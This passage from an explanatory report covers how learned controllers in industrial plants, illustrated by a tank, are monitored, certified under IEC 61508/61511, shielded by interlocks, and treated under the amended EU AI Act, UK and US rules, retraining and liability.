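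If the probability of an upward move rises to 0.5, the wealth grows by about 2 per cent per step and the alarm comes after roughly 150 steps. If it rises only to 0.45, a stake of 0.2 is too large and the wealth shrinks. With the best stake, one twelfth, the alarm takes about 580 steps, or nearly ten hours at one step per minute. Since nobody knows the size of the error in advance, the monitor divides its initial wealth among several betting strategies. Some give more weight to recent steps or to steps that started from similar states.

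Giacobbe and colleagues tested three versions on models of a heated building, a set of tanks and a system under standard linear feedback control. They changed each system after computing its certificate and ran each setting 50 times.

| Change to the system | Alarms with equal weights | Alarms with more weight on recent steps | Alarms with more weight on similar states | Typical delay of the last version (observations) |
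|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building: 8% more heat loss | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building: 12% more heat loss | 0 | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks: burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No alarm |
| Tanks: burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Feedback 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 | Fewer than half the runs |
| Feedback 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

In the building and the tanks, the condition failed in some states but held on average over the whole run, so the version that compared similar states was much better at detecting the failure. When the feedback was 5 per cent weaker, the condition failed at every step, but each version missed the failure in more than half of the runs because the error was small compared with the random variation.

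They also monitored 16 pairs of neural controllers and neural certificates under altered conditions. The version based on similar states raised alarms in 43 per cent of runs, against about 11 per cent for the other two versions. Unlike for the other three systems, they had no exact calculation of where the condition failed, so it is unclear how many alarms there should have been.

If such a monitor raises no alarm, that is therefore only weak evidence that the certificate still holds. An alarm is much stronger evidence that it no longer holds, though a drifting gauge could cause one as easily as a change in the plant. Alarms can also come late, and at one observation per minute the typical delay for the tanks was 20 days. Engineers can use the monitor to decide when to measure the plant again and recompute the certificate, but they need interlocks to stop an overflow in the meantime.

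## Getting the system approved and keeping the approval valid

Before a learned controller can run the tank, someone who did not build it has to accept the evidence for it. This may be an independent assessor, a regulator, an insurer or the operator's own safety department. These reviewers start from the ways the plant could hurt people, so a proof that the level stays between 1 and 9 is of little use to them until someone links it to a particular hazard.

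### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

Most industrial approvals build on IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, which is safety that depends on electrical or programmable equipment working correctly. For process plants such as the tank, engineers use IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems (IEC, 2026). These are the sensors, logic and switches that carry out safety functions. IEC 62061 is the equivalent for machinery. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of the third edition is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027.

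The usual procedure has five steps:

1. In a hazard analysis, engineers and operators list what could go wrong, why, and with what consequences, and decide how much risk is tolerable.
2. They define safety functions, each of which detects a dangerous condition and brings the plant to a safe state. For the tank, one function cuts power to the pump when the level rises above 9.
3. They give each function a safety integrity level (SIL), which states how reliable it has to be.
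4. They build and test the function with the methods that the standard prescribes for that level.
5. Someone independent of the project assesses the result.

| SIL | Failures, if the plant needs the function at most once a year | Dangerous failures, if the plant needs it more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 occasions | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 occasions | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
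| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 occasions | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 occasions | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

These rates concern random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Design mistakes don't occur at a measurable rate, so the standard controls them by prescribing how engineers specify, write and check the software. It calls the result systematic capability, which the third edition distinguishes more clearly from the required SIL, according to IEC (2026). Temporal logic helps only with design mistakes. The 2010 edition recommends formal methods for software at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4.

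A safety case is a written argument for a claim, such as "the tank overflows less than once in 500 years". It divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

| Item | Its place in the safety case | What an assessor will want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Safety requirements, for the level limits; operating requirements, for most delivery deadlines | Whether it covers every hazard on the list |
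| Plant model | Assumptions behind every proof | Which measurements support the maximum demand and the command delay |
| Shield | A safety function if the argument relies on it, otherwise part of the ordinary controls | How reliable its gauge, processor and relay are |
| Certificate | Verification that one policy meets the formula on the model | Which version of the policy, and who checked the proof |
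| Test record | Validation, and later evidence from use | Whether the tested version is the one now running |

BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a draft of the third edition's software part, requires engineers to specify the software safety functions, and a formula could supply that specification. The delivery part of the tank formula should stay out of the safety requirements, because a late delivery is usually a commercial problem. Including it would force the operator to build and maintain the delivery logic to the same standard as the overflow protection.

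### When a conventional interlock protects the tank

The simplest way to get approval is to give the learned controller no safety function. A float switch just above level 9 cuts power to the pump through its own relay, whatever the policy commands. The distillation column at Yokkaichi also kept its existing interlocks.

ISO/IEC (2024) includes this arrangement in the scope of TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The report also covers AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one. As Nemko, a certification company, points out, it contains guidance and no mandatory requirements. For the tank, the requirements come from IEC 61511 and apply to the interlock:

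- It needs its own sensor. If the policy and the interlock share a gauge that reads low, the policy overfills the tank and the interlock does not react.
- The policy must have no means of disabling or adjusting it.
- It must act in time even with the pump at full rate and every outlet closed, because a learned policy may create situations that the old controller never did.

The engineers must also estimate how often the policy will trigger the interlock. Suppose an overflow would flood a room where people work, and the operator accepts one overflow in 500 years. Under the old controller, the level reached the float switch once every ten years, so the interlock could fail on 1 occasion in 50, which is SIL 1. If the learned policy drives the level there once every two years, the interlock may fail on only 1 occasion in 250, which is SIL 2, and the existing float switch may be inadequate.

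Confirming the rate of one trip every two years from plant records would take six years without a single trip. It is better to assume that the policy's actions would always overfill the tank without the interlock, because the engineers then don't need to know how often the policy makes mistakes. Under this assumption, every dangerous failure of the interlock causes an overflow, so the interlock may fail dangerously at most once in 500 years, or 4.4 million hours. This rate also corresponds to SIL 2.

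With this arrangement, applying formal methods to the policy adds almost no credit in the safety calculation. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume a rate of dangerous failures below one per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, however good the evidence. A formula and a certificate can still pay for themselves by reducing trips and late deliveries.

An interlock also needs a safe state to switch to. Stopping the pump prevents an overflow but makes the tank more likely to run dry. If the tank supplies a fire main, an empty tank is also a hazard, so the operator needs a second safety function, such as a valve that opens a reserve supply at level 1.

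### When the shield carries a safety claim

Some plants have no simple safe state, or lose too much production whenever an interlock trips. Their engineers may want the safety case to rely on the shield or on the policy itself.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety methods are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to show that the technology has the required properties, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft third edition applies to Class I on its own and to Class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it applies integrity levels only to the hardware. The draft software part is less clear because its scope lists Classes II and III together without conditions.

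TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469. ISO/IEC registered part 1, which will contain the requirements, in May 2024. Part 2 is guidance, and its proposed scope again includes conventional safety functions around AI. Part 3 contains worked examples, and ISO/IEC lists 11 April 2026 as the end of the comment period on its committee draft. Anyone making a Class II claim in late 2026 is therefore working largely from drafts.

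A shield like the tank's can avoid most of this difficulty. In the plant, it runs as a fixed table of 13 states and their permitted commands. Engineers can review the table as ordinary software, so it should belong to Class I even if a neural network proposes the commands. A shield that relies on a learned estimate of risk lacks this advantage. The sampled shields of Brorholt and colleagues have no proof, so a safety case would have to present them as statistical evidence.

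If a plant relies on the shield for safety, the gauge, the processor and the pump relay become part of the safety function, and their combined failure rate must meet the SIL. The shield may have to block the policy's actions several times a day, so the stricter right-hand column of the SIL table applies. The draft software part also includes requirements for support tools, which would cover the program that computed the shield's table.

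A claim about the policy itself is much harder to support. A certificate may show that the network meets the formula on the model, but in conventional software assurance, engineers are also expected to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They can't do this with a neural network, because no particular weights implement a requirement such as "stop before level 9".

Aviation offers the best precedent for accepting a proof in place of tests. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods to the airborne software standard DO-178C. The supplement lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the property could be false, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption. If the proof concerns the source code, the manufacturer must also show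 that it still holds for the compiled program. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory. Airbus had already used proofs in place of unit tests for some of the A380's software.

The DO-333 precedent applies better to a shield than to a policy. DO-333 covers whether software meets its requirements, and aircraft makers establish in a separate process that those requirements make the aircraft safe. For the tank, it would support the claim that the shield's program implements the table correctly, but not the claim that customers never draw more than 2 units per step.

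### European law after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation, event logs, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two ways in which a system becomes high-risk:

- It is a safety component of a product (or is itself a product) covered by certain EU product laws, and that product needs a third-party assessment.
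- It has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For industrial plants, the relevant entry is safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for product safety components from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

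The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. In the tank example, a policy that only saves energy is outside the definition if an independent float switch prevents the overflow. If nothing else would stop the overflow and people could be hurt, the policy is a safety component, even if its maker sells it as an optimiser. Separating the policy from the safety function therefore helps with the law as well as with the standards.

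The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk, but not an AI system that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. Its examples leave some cases unclear. Detecting anomalies in grid data is high-risk where it supports decisions about critical functions but not where a human operator checks the anomalies, and one system could do both. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission also published them in May, before the amendment changed the definition.

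A tank that serves only one factory's process probably falls outside Annex III. For a public water supply, the provider would assess its own system, because among Annex III systems the Act requires an outside body to assess only some biometric ones.

The amendment moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the classification rule still applies but nearly all the other duties do not apply directly. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risk, concludes that in principle a manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the Act. However, the Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

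The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires a third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers a network frozen after training. A policy behind a conventional interlock avoids the question because the policy performs no safety function. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stayed in Section A, so a learned safety component in a pressurised tank could still be subject to the full AI Act from August 2028.

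The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers not to wait for the new standards. It says that, until they appear, risk assessments should follow current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology, to limit liability.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Neither country has an equivalent of these high-risk rules for industrial control, so approval depends on existing safety law and sector regulators. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published joint considerations for AI in nuclear plants, which relate the safeguards to the consequences of a failure and to how autonomous the system is.

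In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued principles for AI in industrial control that call for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Neither document explains how to use a temporal logic proof as evidence.

### Who signs the specification, and what a change invalidates

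Approving the tank's formula involves decisions that belong to different people, so each should sign for their own part. The safety engineer can answer for the level limits, the operations manager for the delivery deadline, and the instrument engineer for the labelling function. Someone with authority over the plant must sign for the acceptable risk, such as one overflow in 500 years, because other people bear the consequences. ARIA treats setting this risk as an open problem and wants processes in which those affected can deliberate over it. A factory can at least show the proposed figure to its operators and neighbours before anyone signs.

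The approval is for a particular combination of policy, plant and specification. Different changes invalidate different parts of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Formula, interlock, proof of the shield | Certificate, model checking and tests of the policy |
| New customer who raises the maximum demand from 2 to 3 | Level limits in the formula | Hazard analysis, model, shield, certificate and tests |
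| Different level gauge | Formula, and the shield's proof if the errors stay within the assumed margin | Label checks, and the sensor's share of the SIL calculation |
| New rule for which customer comes first | Interlock, and the shield for the level limits | Delivery formula, training and delivery tests |
| Same policy on a new processor | Proofs about the policy, if its outputs are identical | Comparison of outputs, response times and hardware failure rates |

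The first row strongly supports using shields, because a safety claim that rests on a shield remains valid after retraining. The engineers in the Trane buildings retrained their model every day, and no assessor could review a new certificate that often. Evidence from use is harder to apply to a retrained model. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 revises its annex on equipment "proven in use", but four years of operation under one policy are weak evidence for the policy that replaces it.

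In the United States, OSHA's process safety management rule requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them, unless they are replacing a part with an equivalent one. A retrained network can behave differently in every state even if it has the same types of input and output, so it would be unwise to treat it as an equivalent part.

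European law is less clear about retraining. An Annex III system already in service before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The law does not settle whether new network weights count as such a change. For systems that continue to learn, the AI Act accepts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A provider could try to use this rule by documenting a fixed retraining procedure, in which every new policy keeps the same shield and must pass the same tests before it goes live.

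### Trusting a proof made by someone else

A supplier may give the operator a policy and a certificate, and the operator may pass both to an assessor. ARIA points out that the recipient needs good reason to believe the proof is about this specific system, and that the supplier may not want to reveal the details.

The recipient of a proof does not have to trust the software that found it if a simpler program can check it. The tank's shield is a table of 17 permitted combinations of state and command, each with three possible demands. An assessor therefore has to check 51 cases to confirm that the next state is also in the table, which takes an afternoon by hand. ARIA's plan depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. Neural certificates may not be much easier to check, since the check in the earlier four-variable example had to cover about 60 billion cells.

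To show that the proof belongs to the delivered system, the supplier can compute cryptographic fingerprints of the network, the model, the formula and the labelling code, and record them in the certificate. The plant's computer then loads a policy only if its fingerprint matches. Zero-knowledge proofs can show a recipient that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. ARIA mentions them as one way to protect trade secrets, but says such techniques need further work at this scale.

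A fingerprint does not show that the model describes the plant. An assessor who reran the Danfoss calculation, for example, would have got the same misleading detection rate. The recipient therefore needs a readable model, the measurements behind the model's limits, and permission to replay its own logs. An assessor can also check whether the formula correctly classifies a few runs that the supplier has never seen.

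Under the amended AI Act, a company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply it with documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. An operator who plans to rely on a purchased optimiser for safety should therefore first check the supplier's conditions for such a restriction.

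### When the specification was met and somebody was hurt

The tank's policy could wear the pump out by switching it every minute, until the pump bursts and injures a worker. The policy would have satisfied its formula throughout, because nobody had included a limit on switching in the formula.

Satisfying the formula is unlikely to be a defence in itself. Under British safety law, an employer has to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, and a limit on pump starts costs very little. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove negligence. A court asks whether the product provided the safety people are entitled to expect, which the supplier's own formula does not define. The directive does not cover damage to property used only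 for professional purposes, so the contract would determine who pays for a damaged pump. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some claims easier to prove.

The written specification still matters because it records who decided what. If the operator signed a list of hazards that included pump wear and the supplier left wear out of the formula, the supplier is in a weak position. The operator is in a weak position if it declined to set a limit when the supplier asked about wear.

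The proof holds only while the plant stays within the model, so a contract can make the supplier responsible for the controller's behaviour under that condition and the operator responsible for maintaining it, for example by not connecting a customer who draws 3 units at a time. If the shield logs the first observation outside its model, the log entry gives the date on which responsibility shifted. Such a clause settles claims between the two companies but cannot take away an injured worker's rights.

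### Scarce skills

The work needs people who can read a formula, know how the pump fails, and understand what a statistical test of a neural network proves. Zhao and Campos considered LTL too difficult for most process experts, and few logicians have experience running a chemical plant. A shortage of people with this combination of skills is therefore a plausible inference, but none of the sources reports how many there are.

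Assessors face the same difficulty. IEC says the third edition of IEC 61508 has more detailed competence requirements and new rules on the independence of assurance work. An operator may therefore have to find two such specialists, one to build the safety argument and another, with no stake in the project, to challenge it. The EU's new codes for assessment bodies have separate categories for systems that learn from their environment and systems based on logic, search and optimisation. A body that assesses a learned policy together with its shield may need to be competent in both.

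The amended AI Act requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level. Reviewing a change takes far more expertise than this requirement ensures. A plant with only one specialist also risks losing its approval when that person leaves, because someone must be able to tell which proofs still hold after the next retraining or pump replacement.
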